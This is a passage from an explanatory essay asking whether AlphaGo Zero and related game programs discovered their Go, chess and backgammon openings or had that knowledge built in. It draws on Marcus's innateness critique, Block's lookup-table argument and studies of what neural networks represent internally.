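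In another interview, *Richard Sutton*, Patel asks whether the lesson will hold for future AI systems. Sutton answers that it is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next 70 years. He still attributes AlphaZero's improvement over AlphaGo to learning from experience without human knowledge.

David Silver, a former student of Sutton's, joined him in extending the argument beyond games in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They expect a new generation of AI agents to become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience". Their reason is again the ceiling argument, that what systems can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*).

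### Backgammon openings that experts adopted

Sutton calls AlphaGo a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed in the early 1990s. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around the board in opposite directions. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimated the expected result of a position and chose the move with the best estimate. After each move, training shifted the earlier estimates towards the new one, and at the end of the game it shifted them towards the actual result. Over many games, the effect of the results spread from estimates for the last moves back to estimates for the first. AlphaGo Zero instead trained its value estimates directly on the final result.

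TD-Gammon played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 differently from experts. For 30 years, nearly all experts had used the 1 to place a single checker on a valuable nearby point. This play, called slotting, gains a strong position if the opponent fails to hit the checker. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to move one of its two rearmost checkers, splitting the pair.

In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published an analysis in which the program had played out the competing moves many times with different dice rolls, and splitting did better. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting with these rolls had almost disappeared from tournament play.

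TD-Gammon's preference is in one way better evidence for the discovery view than the joseki, because it was the opposite of what nearly every expert did and so can't have come from copying them. When a program plays the same opening as people, one can always suspect that human knowledge got in somehow. Although the analysis relied on the program's own play, the tournament results gave it some independent support.

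TD-Gammon had more help than AlphaGo Zero. In his first experiments, Tesauro gave the network only the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games, the best of these networks played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Later versions, including those that played against experts, also received Neurogammon's handmade features, which encoded expert concepts such as the strength of a blockade. The advice that changed expert openings therefore came from a program that used some human knowledge, though it hadn't learned from human games.

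Sutton also overstates TD-Gammon's results when he tells Patel that it beat the world's best players. Tesauro reports that all three versions lost narrowly, by 13 points over 51 games, 7 points over 38 and 1 point over 40.

Tesauro doubted that the method would work as well in Go. Backgammon's dice forced TD-Gammon into a wide range of positions. He warned that without dice, a program might settle on a terrible strategy that worked only against itself, and that it would need another source of randomness. AlphaGo Zero got this randomness from its random choice of early moves and the noise in its search. Earlier programs had not learned to play Go well from self-play. Two that Silver and colleagues describe, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level.

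### Twelve chess openings

AlphaGo Zero's method also worked in other games, which makes it less likely that DeepMind had fitted it to Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights and using the same settings apart from the amount of noise. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program with handmade evaluation rules, after four hours of training. It then played 100 games against Stockfish without losing any.

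Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero frequently played each of the 12 most common human openings in its training games. These openings each appear more than 100,000 times in an online database. The paper plots each opening's share of the training games over time, and some openings became popular and later faded. As with the joseki in Go, AlphaZero did not necessarily keep the human openings it had played.

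How impressive this is depends on how frequently the program played these openings. A chess opening can be very short. The French Defence, for example, begins with one particular move by each side, and each side has 20 possible first moves, so random play would produce that beginning about once in 400 games. Finding such an opening therefore takes no skill, but playing it much more often than chance requires the search or the network to favour it.

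Silver and colleagues also had AlphaZero play 100 games against Stockfish from each of the 12 openings, and it scored clearly higher from every one. They conclude that it had mastered a wide range of chess. The matches show that it could handle the positions these openings lead to, but are not evidence that it would have chosen the openings, because the test imposed them.

### What move 37 can show

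An earlier version of AlphaGo made the most famous departure from human play by a program. In the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, it played its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, unusually high for that stage of the game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo.

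Google Arts & Culture quotes a Go player, apparently Fan Hui, as saying that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human choosing this move. Those odds don't quite support his further claim that no experienced player would ever have played it, because Google DeepMind's page about AlphaGo gives the same odds for move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee found and which helped him win.

With such a low prior, the search could easily have passed over move 37. As a rough guide, under the bonus formula for AlphaGo Zero's search with *k* set to 1, an untried move with a prior of 0.3 has a bonus of 0.3 after one simulation, but one with a prior of 0.0001 needs nine million simulations to reach the same bonus. As *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out, the move must have had a very high average value to win the search anyway.

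That value came partly from fast playouts and partly from the value network, which was trained on the results of AlphaGo's games against itself. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that search and self-play can override a preference learned from people, but it cannot show that a program would find such moves from the rules alone. Both this version of AlphaGo and the program that played the value network's training games had started by imitating human players.

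Even AlphaGo's successors only discovered strategies within a game that people had supplied. Hassabis says a system would have to create a game as deep and elegant as Go to achieve what he calls true original invention.

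## The case that much of the knowledge was built in

Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo Zero started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Three months later, Marcus (2018), a cognitive scientist at New York University, replied in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that its designers had given it a good deal of structure to start with. He accepts that the program learned without human games, but in his view its success illustrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

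### Marcus's argument

Marcus treats the abilities of any mind or machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for the algorithms a system starts with, *r* for the formats it uses to represent the world, *k* for its initial knowledge and *e* for its experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and almost no *a*, perhaps only a rule for adjusting its weights after a reward. Before it gained any experience, AlphaGo Zero had tree search (mostly *a*), a board-shaped input (*r*) and the rules of Go.

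No learning system can start completely blank. Marcus cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so one that does well at Go must make assumptions that suit Go. Even Alan Turing, whom Buckner quotes in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, compared a child's brain to a notebook with "rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets". The disagreement is about how much built-in mechanism AlphaGo Zero had and what that mechanism contributed.

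Marcus compares the program with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. That system had no rules, symmetries or tree search. Marcus assumes that it could not have mastered Go without changes and infers that AlphaGo Zero's strength comes partly from its extra structure. He also suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and didn't report the failure, but he gives no evidence.

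He also points to the people involved. One of the paper's seventeen authors was Fan Hui, the European Go champion, and ten had worked on the first AlphaGo. They knew which designs had worked in computer Go. But expertise does not guarantee a good design. NeuroGo's network was designed around Go concepts such as territory and the connections between stones, but the program never got beyond a weak amateur level.

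Marcus considers it indisputable that DeepMind removed less human knowledge than it claimed, but he says his case that AI in general needs more built-in structure is weaker. He later developed that case in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), which proposes combining learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning. He regards AlphaGo Zero's mixture of neural networks and tree search as close to the kind of hybrid he favours.

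For the openings, what matters is whether any of this structure could have told the program which corner moves to play.

### The four items on DeepMind's list

Silver and colleagues' list of the program's Go knowledge contains the items that would have to be replaced before the program could learn a different game.

The first thing built into AlphaGo Zero was the rules of Go, which included the legal moves in each position, the board that would result from each move and the conditions for ending a game. In principle, the rules determine how good every opening is under perfect play, but they don't include a list of good openings. They also include the 7.5 points that White receives, a number people chose to make up for Black's first move. This number affects how evenly matched the two sides are, but it doesn't specify any corner sequence. Building in the rules is no objection to the view that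 the openings came from them.

A later DeepMind program, MuZero, did not use the game's rules in its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how a network that learned to predict what moves lead to replaced them. The network turns the board into an internal summary. For each candidate move, it produces a new summary and uses it to estimate the next move probabilities and the winner. The summaries do not have to correspond to real boards. MuZero became slightly stronger at Go than AlphaZero, and it matched a search that used the real rules even when it searched about 100 times longer than in training.

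MuZero still learned from games played under the rules. Its environment tracked the real board, restricted its actual moves to legal ones and supplied the result. MuZero also kept tree search, convolution and the board-shaped input, so it is evidence against Marcus on only one item. Marcus had expected DeepMind to need a broader set of machinery to handle both board games and Atari. MuZero played both with the same basic algorithm, but Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches helped much less in Atari, which fits Marcus's view that tree search particularly suits board games.

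The second item is the scoring method. Human players usually agree at the end of a game which stones are as good as captured, but a program making random moves cannot do that. DeepMind therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which counts each player's stones left on the board and the empty points they surround. A player has to capture doomed stones before passing, or they count for the opponent. This changes how the program finishes a game but is unlikely to change the opening, because the result is normally the same as under the Chinese rules DeepMind used for matches.

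The third is the shape of the input. The network received 17 grids of 19×19 points: eight for the recent positions of its own stones, eight for the opponent's and one for the colour to play. The grids show which points are neighbours and where the edges are, so the network didn't have to learn this from the games. This probably made the value of corners easier to learn, but the grids don't indicate whether to play on the 3-3 point or the 4-4 point, or how to answer either move.

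Finally, AlphaGo Zero exploited the board's symmetry by using all eight rotations and reflections of a position in both training and search. This made all corner sequences, good and bad, quicker to learn and did not favour any particular joseki.

AlphaZero later learned Go without using these symmetries and beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, so the symmetries were not necessary for strong play. However, AlphaZero trained on 21 million games, compared with 4.9 million for AlphaGo Zero, and the match doesn't show how much training the symmetries had saved.

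DeepMind also left out some knowledge that other programs relied on. A group of stones needs *eyes*, empty points that it encloses, to be safe from capture. Filling one's own eye is nearly always a terrible move. All previous programs ruled it out in advance, according to Silver and colleagues, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn to avoid it.

### Tree search, convolution and tuned settings

The list covers only what DeepMind would have to replace for another game, so it leaves out tree search and convolution, the two parts of the design that Marcus considers most important.

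Tree search assumes that two players take turns and that each wants to win. It applies the same formula to every legal move, so it has no built-in preference for a corner sequence. It may still have influenced which openings the program found first, because a short search can more easily detect a move that gains an advantage within a few turns than one whose advantage comes much later.

A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, covering 3×3 points in AlphaGo Zero, at every place on the board. Once the layer has learned to detect a shape in one place, it can detect that shape everywhere. Silver and colleagues say this suits Go because the game's rules are the same across the board and depend on which points are adjacent. AlphaZero still mastered chess, which they consider a poorer fit because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

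Marcus connects convolution with openings by noting that much Go knowledge concerns local patterns, including joseki, that have roughly the same outcome wherever they appear. This is truer of small fighting shapes than of joseki, which depend on the two edges of a corner. A sequence from the upper right corner has to be reflected to work in the upper left, because the side edge is on the opposite side. Convolution helps a program learn the pieces of a joseki, but symmetry does more to help it apply the whole sequence in other corners.

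Marcus also predicted that he would be "astonished" if DeepMind could match AlphaGo Zero in a comparable training time without convolution or something that served a similar purpose. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this prediction in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They replaced convolution with a vision transformer, a type of network in which every part of the board can draw on information from every other part, and trained it only on games it played against itself.

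The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker when both used the same amount of computation to choose moves, as Marcus would expect. But it was about as strong as the best professionals when it searched 32,768 positions per move. According to *Vision transformer*, a web page from the same project, the transformer won two of three games against professionals. Convolution therefore saves computing power but isn't necessary for strong play. The experiment doesn't show that a program can do without built-in structure, since a transformer also applies the same weights to different parts of its input.

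AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, but it had less visible help from its search settings, which already reflected experience of Go. Silver and colleagues tuned these settings using a network from a preliminary run, then tuned them again for the 40-day version using the network from the three-day run.

These settings are a few numbers that apply to the whole board. Raising the exploration constant *k*, for example, could change how soon the program finds an unusual joseki, but it can't encode the joseki. The designers' decision to vary the first 30 moves of each self-play game didn't encode any joseki either. It treated the opening differently from the rest of the game, but it made the program try more openings without favouring any particular one.

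AlphaZero used nearly the same settings in three games, which is a partial check on whether its results depended on tuning for each game. But Silver and colleagues kept AlphaGo Zero's settings unless they stated otherwise, so AlphaZero may have used values that DeepMind had tuned on Go.

### How much the network design added

The best evidence that design matters is DeepMind's comparison of four networks. Silver and colleagues trained them all on the last 2 million games of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run and combined each with the same search, at five seconds per move. Two had the plain convolutional layers of AlphaGo Lee, and two had residual blocks, which add a block's input to the output of its layers. Within each pair, one design used separate policy and value networks and the other combined them.

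Residual layers added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. A 600-point lead means winning about 97 percent of games. Together, the two gains are slightly larger than the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. A program's strength can therefore depend on its network design as much as on its training games.

The first gain is due to depth as well as the skipping connections, since the residual networks had 20 blocks of about two layers each, while the plain ones had 12 layers. Silver and colleagues attribute the second gain partly to faster computation, but mainly to the combined network having to find a description of the position that serves both tasks. The combined network predicted professional moves slightly less accurately than separate networks did, but predicted winners better.

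Neither change contains information about Go. DeepMind took the residual design from image recognition, and a combined network can be used for any game with moves and a winner. The experiment also doesn't show which designs would have discovered the joseki, because all four networks learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had already played at a high level.

### How much handmade features helped

Handmade features are closer to what people ordinarily mean by knowledge of Go. The first AlphaGo's policy network took 48 grids as input. Twelve showed the stones and how recently players had placed them. Most of the others were handmade features, including how many empty points adjoined a group and whether a ladder (a capturing sequence that can run across the board) would succeed.

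Silver and colleagues report that the network predicted 57.0 percent of human moves with all the features and 55.7 percent with only the board and the move history. But the first network was also larger, with 256 filters, or pattern detectors, in each layer instead of 192. With 192 filters in both networks and no averaging over rotated boards, the figures were 55.4 and 54.7 percent, so the features added only about 0.7 percentage points.

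The ladder features made a larger difference to playing strength than to prediction accuracy. The network without them won 30 percent of its games against the network with them when neither used search, and 34 percent when both used AlphaGo's search. A few extra correct predictions can matter a great deal if they prevent the loss of a large group. Some joseki work only if a ladder does, so the features could also help a program choose between openings. But they show only whether the ladder works in the current position, and the network still has to learn how to use that information.

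Those networks learned from human games. For self-play, the best measurements come from KataGo, an open-source program that started from random moves and originally used no outside games. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) removed one technique at a time in training runs of about two days and estimated how much longer the program would need to reach the same strength without it.

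| What Wu removed | Specific to Go? | Training time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | Yes | 1.65 times as long |
| Combining information from the whole board inside the network | No | 1.60 times |
| Handmade features and two small adjustments to passing | Yes | 1.55 times |
| Mixing long and short searches during self-play | No | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | No | 1.30 times |
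| Forcing the search to explore more, then removing the wasted visits from the training targets | No | 1.25 times |

The two techniques specific to Go together make training about 2.6 times as fast, the four general ones about 3.6 times, and all six about 9.1 times. These figures come from multiplying the individual speedups, which assumes that the effects are independent. Wu did not test that assumption. KataGo's full advantage was larger. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero for Go, with about one-fiftieth of the computing power. Wu suspects that the short runs understate the benefit of some techniques and attributes part of the remaining difference to implementation.

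Predicting ownership is especially relevant to corners. From a finished game, AlphaGo Zero learned only who had won, while KataGo also learned who owned each point in a corner. If KataGo had misjudged the corner, the error showed up in its ownership prediction there, even if the game was won elsewhere on the board. KataGo's designers chose ownership as something to predict, but they didn't specify which sequence of moves would secure it.

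KataGo also weakens one of Marcus's comparisons with people. He observed that a person can move to a board of a different size, while AlphaGo Zero would probably have to start learning again. A single KataGo network can play on boards from 9×9 to 19×19, but it can do so because Wu included the different sizes in its training, which is not quite the flexibility Marcus had in mind.

### Stored moves, handmade features and learning structure

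"Built-in knowledge" can mean an opening book, a ladder detector or a convolutional layer. One way to distinguish them is to ask what the designers would have to change to make a program play a particular joseki.

The designers of a program with an opening book can change how it opens by editing the book. If the book pairs a position with a move at the 3-3 point, they can replace that move with one at the 4-4 point, and the program will play it the next time the position arises. The designers, or the players whose games they copied, have already chosen the opening in such a program, whereas AlphaGo Zero had no book of stored moves.

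Handmade features give the designers much less control than stored moves do. The designers could add a grid that marks every successful ladder, and the program might then learn the joseki that depend on ladders sooner, but whether it played them would still depend on what it learned from the results of its games. A very specific feature, such as one that marks the next move of every known joseki, would be closer to a stored move, but the features of AlphaGo and KataGo described simple facts about the position.

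The designers had no way to enter a joseki into general learning structure, such as tree search, convolution or a combined network. They could change the structure and see whether the openings changed, but they couldn't choose the result in advance.

Marcus is therefore right that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate, and the measurements support him on how much design matters. They don't show that the designers supplied the openings. The program's structure may still have made some openings easier to discover than others, in which case a differently designed program would have settled on different joseki. The experiments on MuZero, KataGo and the vision transformer don't test this, because they measured playing strength, and two equally strong programs can prefer different openings.

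## The case that matching moves say little about what a system knows

Sceptics doubt that playing joseki shows that a program knows something about openings. They are questioning an assumption made both by people who think AlphaGo Zero discovered its openings and by people who think its designers built them in. A program can find the same move by looking it up, by imitating the players it trained on or by calculating, and the game record doesn't show which method it used.

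Sceptics accept that AlphaGo Zero was strong and that it had no hidden opening book, since its developers published the design. They doubt what people infer from its games. Silver and colleagues write that the program came to understand influence and territory, but a system could make moves that fit those concepts without anything inside it corresponding to them.

### Block's lookup table

The classic argument comes from the philosopher Ned Block. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) attacks the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. This idea grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

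Block imagines a machine built for a test that lasts an hour. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in that time, so a large team could in principle list every one in which the second party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C. The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the cleverness in its replies belongs to the people who wrote the list.

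In a second version of Block's thought experiment, the programmers store one reply to each remark the judge could make at each point in the conversation. An opening book has the same structure, with board positions in place of remarks. The grandmasters who compiled Deep Blue's book by hand chose its moves in advance, as Block's programmers choose the replies.

Block also describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with White on one board and Black on the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He plays at grandmaster level in both games, but his moves are no evidence that he is good at chess.

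Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour, such as searching a list, don't count as intelligence. He doesn't require an intelligent system to work like a person, and would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds processed information quite differently from ours.

Block answers the objection that nobody could build the machine by arguing that it only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. He considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

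That reply is good enough for a dispute about a definition, but it makes the argument less useful for judging real programs. There are 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², ways to arrange black stones, white stones and empty points on a Go board, including illegal arrangements. No table could hold them all, so a table can't plausibly explain how a program wins whole games. But a table can easily hold a 12-move joseki, so playing joseki is some of the weakest evidence that a program does more than look moves up.

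Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, suggested that the definition also require an intelligent system to respond sensibly without letting its search grow exponentially. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the new requirement is about the system's internal processing. Someone who rules out a giant table because it wouldn't fit into a program's memory has a good reason, but it likewise depends on knowing the machine's limits as well as its moves.

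A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, behaviour may still be the right thing to study, provided the tests cover enough of it.

### Three players and one joseki

Suppose three programs each play Black in the same 12-move joseki and make the same six moves. The first has an opening book and plays a random legal move if the position isn't in the book. The second is a policy network that learned from human games and always plays its top choice without search. The third uses tree search with a weak network, and finds the joseki moves because the alternatives lose stones within a few turns.

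In the next game, White makes a mistake at move 8 that isn't in the book. Black can now capture two stones with a short sequence.

| Program | How it found the joseki moves | What it does after White's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Opening book | Looked up the position | Finds no match and plays a random legal move |
| Policy network without search | Gave them the highest probability, as in its training games | Plays what usually works in similar positions, which may be the next joseki move, and may miss the capture |
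| Search with a weak network | Found that other moves lost stones | Probably finds the capture, because it is only a few moves away |

A different surprise move could reverse the order of the last two. If Black can punish White's odd move only by building influence that becomes useful 80 moves later, a short search won't reach the benefit, and the weak network's evaluation won't reflect it. The policy network may do better if strong players answered similar moves in its training games.

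An observer can't tell from the moves of the first game which program is playing. If the observer first considers all three equally likely, and all three are certain to play the joseki, the probabilities remain at one third each, even after the observer watches the same joseki another hundred times.

White's mistake does change the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of starting the capture is 0.3 percent for the book's random move, 30 percent for the policy network and 95 percent for the search. If Black captures, the probabilities that Black is using each one become about 0.2, 24 and 76 percent. One unusual reply can therefore be better evidence than many repetitions. These numbers apply only if nobody has added White's mistake to the book, because with that extra line the book would answer perfectly.

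In 1996, Deep Blue played a game without its handmade opening book. Someone who saw only the opening moves could easily have concluded that the book was working.

### Opening books written by KataGo

People compiled the older opening books or extracted them from human games. The KataGo project has published books for boards from 6×5 to 9×9 that it generated with a learned network and search. A program that follows one of these books can play KataGo's moves without a network or search.

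To make a book, KataGo grows a tree of positions from the empty board. For the 7×7 books, it chose up to 64 positions in each round and searched each one with about 15,000 visits to find the best move not yet in the tree. The search treated moves already in the tree as illegal, so it examined moves it would normally have neglected. A second search of about 7,500 visits, with the new move also banned, estimated how good the remaining moves were. The developers also directed extra analysis to some lines from earlier human work.

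This process corrected some of KataGo's own errors. On the 7×7 board, the corrections affected only side variations, and the main lines hardly changed even after the book grew to 50 times its earlier size. Evaluations on larger boards were less stable. On 8×8, some openings that had looked drawn after millions of visits turned out to be lost, and some apparently losing moves turned out to be as good as any. An expansion in February 2026 made the 9×9 books about 70 percent larger and again changed the expected results of various lines.

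KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) describes one such error. In one position, Black has two moves that are equally good under Japanese rules, but one of them loses under Chinese rules. White can answer that move with a *seki*, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other without losing its own stones. Black then finishes 7 points ahead on the board, 2 short of a draw. KataGo tended to misjudge this variation in live analysis, and expanding the book corrected the mistake.

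In that position, a program that only looks up its move can do better than the network and search that produced the table. An observer who took the correct move as a sign of understanding would credit the lookup program instead of the network and search. The difference appears when the game leaves the book, where only the network and search can still choose a move.

A table can also contain original moves. Analysts long believed that Black should win by 9 points on a 7×7 board under Japanese rules. In 2020, people using KataGo found a cut for White that apparently reduces the margin to 8. A program with this cut in its table would play it without any calculation. So an unfamiliar opening move is no better than a familiar joseki as evidence of how a program chose it, although it can be evidence of where the move came from.

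### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks that have the same behaviour but have learned different things. This counts against a possible reply from defenders of the discovery view, that tables are a special case and two neural networks with the same behaviour have probably learned much the same thing.

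Kumar and colleagues compared two small networks that each draw a single picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, while a program randomly changed the networks behind them. The second had the same layered structure but started with random weights, and the researchers trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull at 256×256 pixels. The two pictures look identical.

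Each neuron produces a value for every pixel, so its activity can also be shown as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network had a patchwork of irregular patterns, with no symmetry until the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink. In the trained network, the changes distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. The researchers call the trained network's internal patterns *fractured*, because the network stores one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because changing one feature disturbs others.

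The evidence covers only three pictures: the skull, a butterfly and an apple. The paper shows only selected examples, although Kumar and colleagues published the full set. To check whether they had looked at the trained network in the wrong way, they changed weights in random directions instead of one at a time, and found the same contrast.

How far this applies to Go is uncertain. The skull has only 65,536 pixels, and the network trained on all of them, so it could succeed without learning a general rule. AlphaGo Zero kept encountering new positions, which favoured rules that work in many positions. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether more varied data would produce better-organised networks. They note that GPT-3, an early language model, added up pencils and pens correctly but failed with chickens and ducks. GPT-4 got both right, but its correct answers don't show whether it uses one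 method of addition or several.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general causal point that two internal representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still differ when someone intervenes. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up to the skull experiment, adds a second training target to influence the representation directly, rewarding regular internal patterns like those in Picbreeder networks. Such a target would be pointless if the correct output already determined how a network was organised inside.

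### Legal moves without a coherent board

A program can score well on a test of its moves while keeping track of almost nothing. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

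A harder test is to compare how a model responds to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The same continuations must be legal after both, so a model that tracks the position should accept the same continuations after either one.

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to transformers trained to predict either turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan or moves in Othello, a board game on an 8×8 grid. The Manhattan models learned from either shortest routes or random ones, and the Othello models from either championship games or computer-generated ones. In a second test, the researchers replaced some of a model's choices with other legal moves, like detours on a taxi ride, and checked whether it could still finish the route or game legally.

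| Model | Passed the same-position test | Valid routes or games without detours | With random detours at 10% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Manhattan, random routes | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Othello, computer-generated games | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The two Othello models look equally good without detours, but the championship model failed once the games became unusual, while the other was barely affected. The shortest-route model did well in ordinary use, where 97 percent of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe, a simple model trained to read information from a network's activations, identified the model's current intersection 91 percent of the time.

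The same-position test is strict, since a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. It may also be unfair to the championship model, which learned to predict what people would play. The order of earlier moves can reflect a player's style, so a good predictor might predict different moves from the same board. Style doesn't explain the illegal moves after detours, which are more convincing evidence.

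These models had to work out the position from a list of moves or turns. AlphaGo Zero received the stones on the board as input, so it could not lose track of them in the same way. The results show that a system can play legally and even skilfully despite large gaps in its knowledge, but they don't show that AlphaGo Zero had such gaps.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a model applies its knowledge to a new task. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's laws should have done this well, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

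Vafa and colleagues also searched for formulas that matched the model's force predictions in five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three did not include the distance between the planet and the sun. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The transformer clearly failed to transfer what it had learned to predicting forces, but the five formulas may not be laws it was using, since fitting a formula to poor predictions can produce almost anything.

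In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced much of the failure to the training setup. The earlier model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it first had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. They used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the past positions during training. They then varied how many past positions the network received.

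When the network was given only two past positions, researchers could read the gravitational force from its activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When a network was given 100, they could read the force less accurately, at about 0.9, but could read the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit at about 0.998. The first network resembled Newton's account of forces, and the second resembled Kepler's earlier description of orbits as ellipses. The second also predicted more accurately over long periods.

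This reply weakens any claim that transformers can't learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits. But it supports the sceptics on the main point, because networks of the same general type predicted well while representing different quantities internally. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for having discovered the underlying law. Their evidence is also incomplete, because being able to read a force from a network does not prove that the network uses it.

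### Which behaviour would count

Much of the evidence for the sceptical view comes from behaviour. Vafa and colleagues found flaws in the championship Othello model by changing its moves and watching what it did next, without examining its activations. Their results are a reason to distrust matching moves in familiar positions as evidence of what a system knows, but they also show that behaviour in unfamiliar positions can be very informative.

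By this standard, AlphaGo Zero's victories are better evidence of knowledge than its joseki. A joseki is a short sequence, but to win most of its games against AlphaGo Master, Zero had to find good moves in thousands of positions that no table could have contained. However, Master was a closely related program trying to win, so the match didn't systematically test unusual positions, where self-play programs have shown surprising weaknesses.

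A better test of opening knowledge would use positions chosen after training had ended, in which the familiar move is sometimes wrong. Joseki that depend on a ladder would suit this test because a single stone on the far side of the board can decide whether the ladder works. A tester could prepare 100 pairs of positions with identical corners, adding a distant stone to one position in each pair so that the best corner move changes. A pair would count only if the program played the best move in both positions. A program that based its move only on the corner would play the same move in both and score 0. One that chose randomly between the two moves would score about 25. A score of 90 would be strong evidence that the program took the distant stone into account.

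The tester should judge the answers by deep analysis or by playing out the games, because comparing them with professional moves would bring back the original problem. Repeating the test with search switched off would help separate what the network had learned from what search found during the game. If the score fell from 90 to 30, most of the ability would depend on search. This could easily happen with AlphaGo Zero, which was far weaker without search.

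The tester could also briefly retrain the network on a related task, such as predicting who will own each point in the corner, as Vafa and colleagues did with gravitational forces. If the network could predict this well in new positions after only a few examples, it had probably already learned something reusable about territory. Retraining might also distinguish the two skull networks, which produce the same picture until someone changes them. Kumar and colleagues expect the Picbreeder network to adapt more easily, but their evidence comes from altering its weights, not from teaching it a new picture.

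## Whether the game itself dictates the openings

AlphaGo Zero and human professionals arrived independently at some of the same corner sequences. The obvious explanation is that the moves are good, so any strong enough player will end up playing them. Part of the agreement could also be luck. If several moves are about equally good, two players can settle on the same one by chance, and a program trained a second time might settle on another.

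Even perfect play might not single out one opening. If neither side made a mistake, each opening move would lead to a fixed final score, and several moves could tie for the best score. The rules would then determine which moves are best, but not which of those to play.

### How surprising a first appearance is

DeepMind dated each of its five joseki by the first time it occurred in 4.9 million self-play games. Suppose that a joseki is six moves long and that both players pick their first six moves at random from all 361 points. The probability of that exact sequence is 1/361⁶, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Rotations and reflections give eight versions of it, so the expected number of appearances in the whole run is

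4,900,000 × 8 / 361⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸.

DeepMind would have to repeat the three-day run more than 50 million times to expect one appearance. This estimate counts only a game's first six moves. If the players may also play elsewhere in between, and only the order of moves inside a 10×10 corner matters, the expected number of appearances per run rises to a few millionths, which is still negligible.

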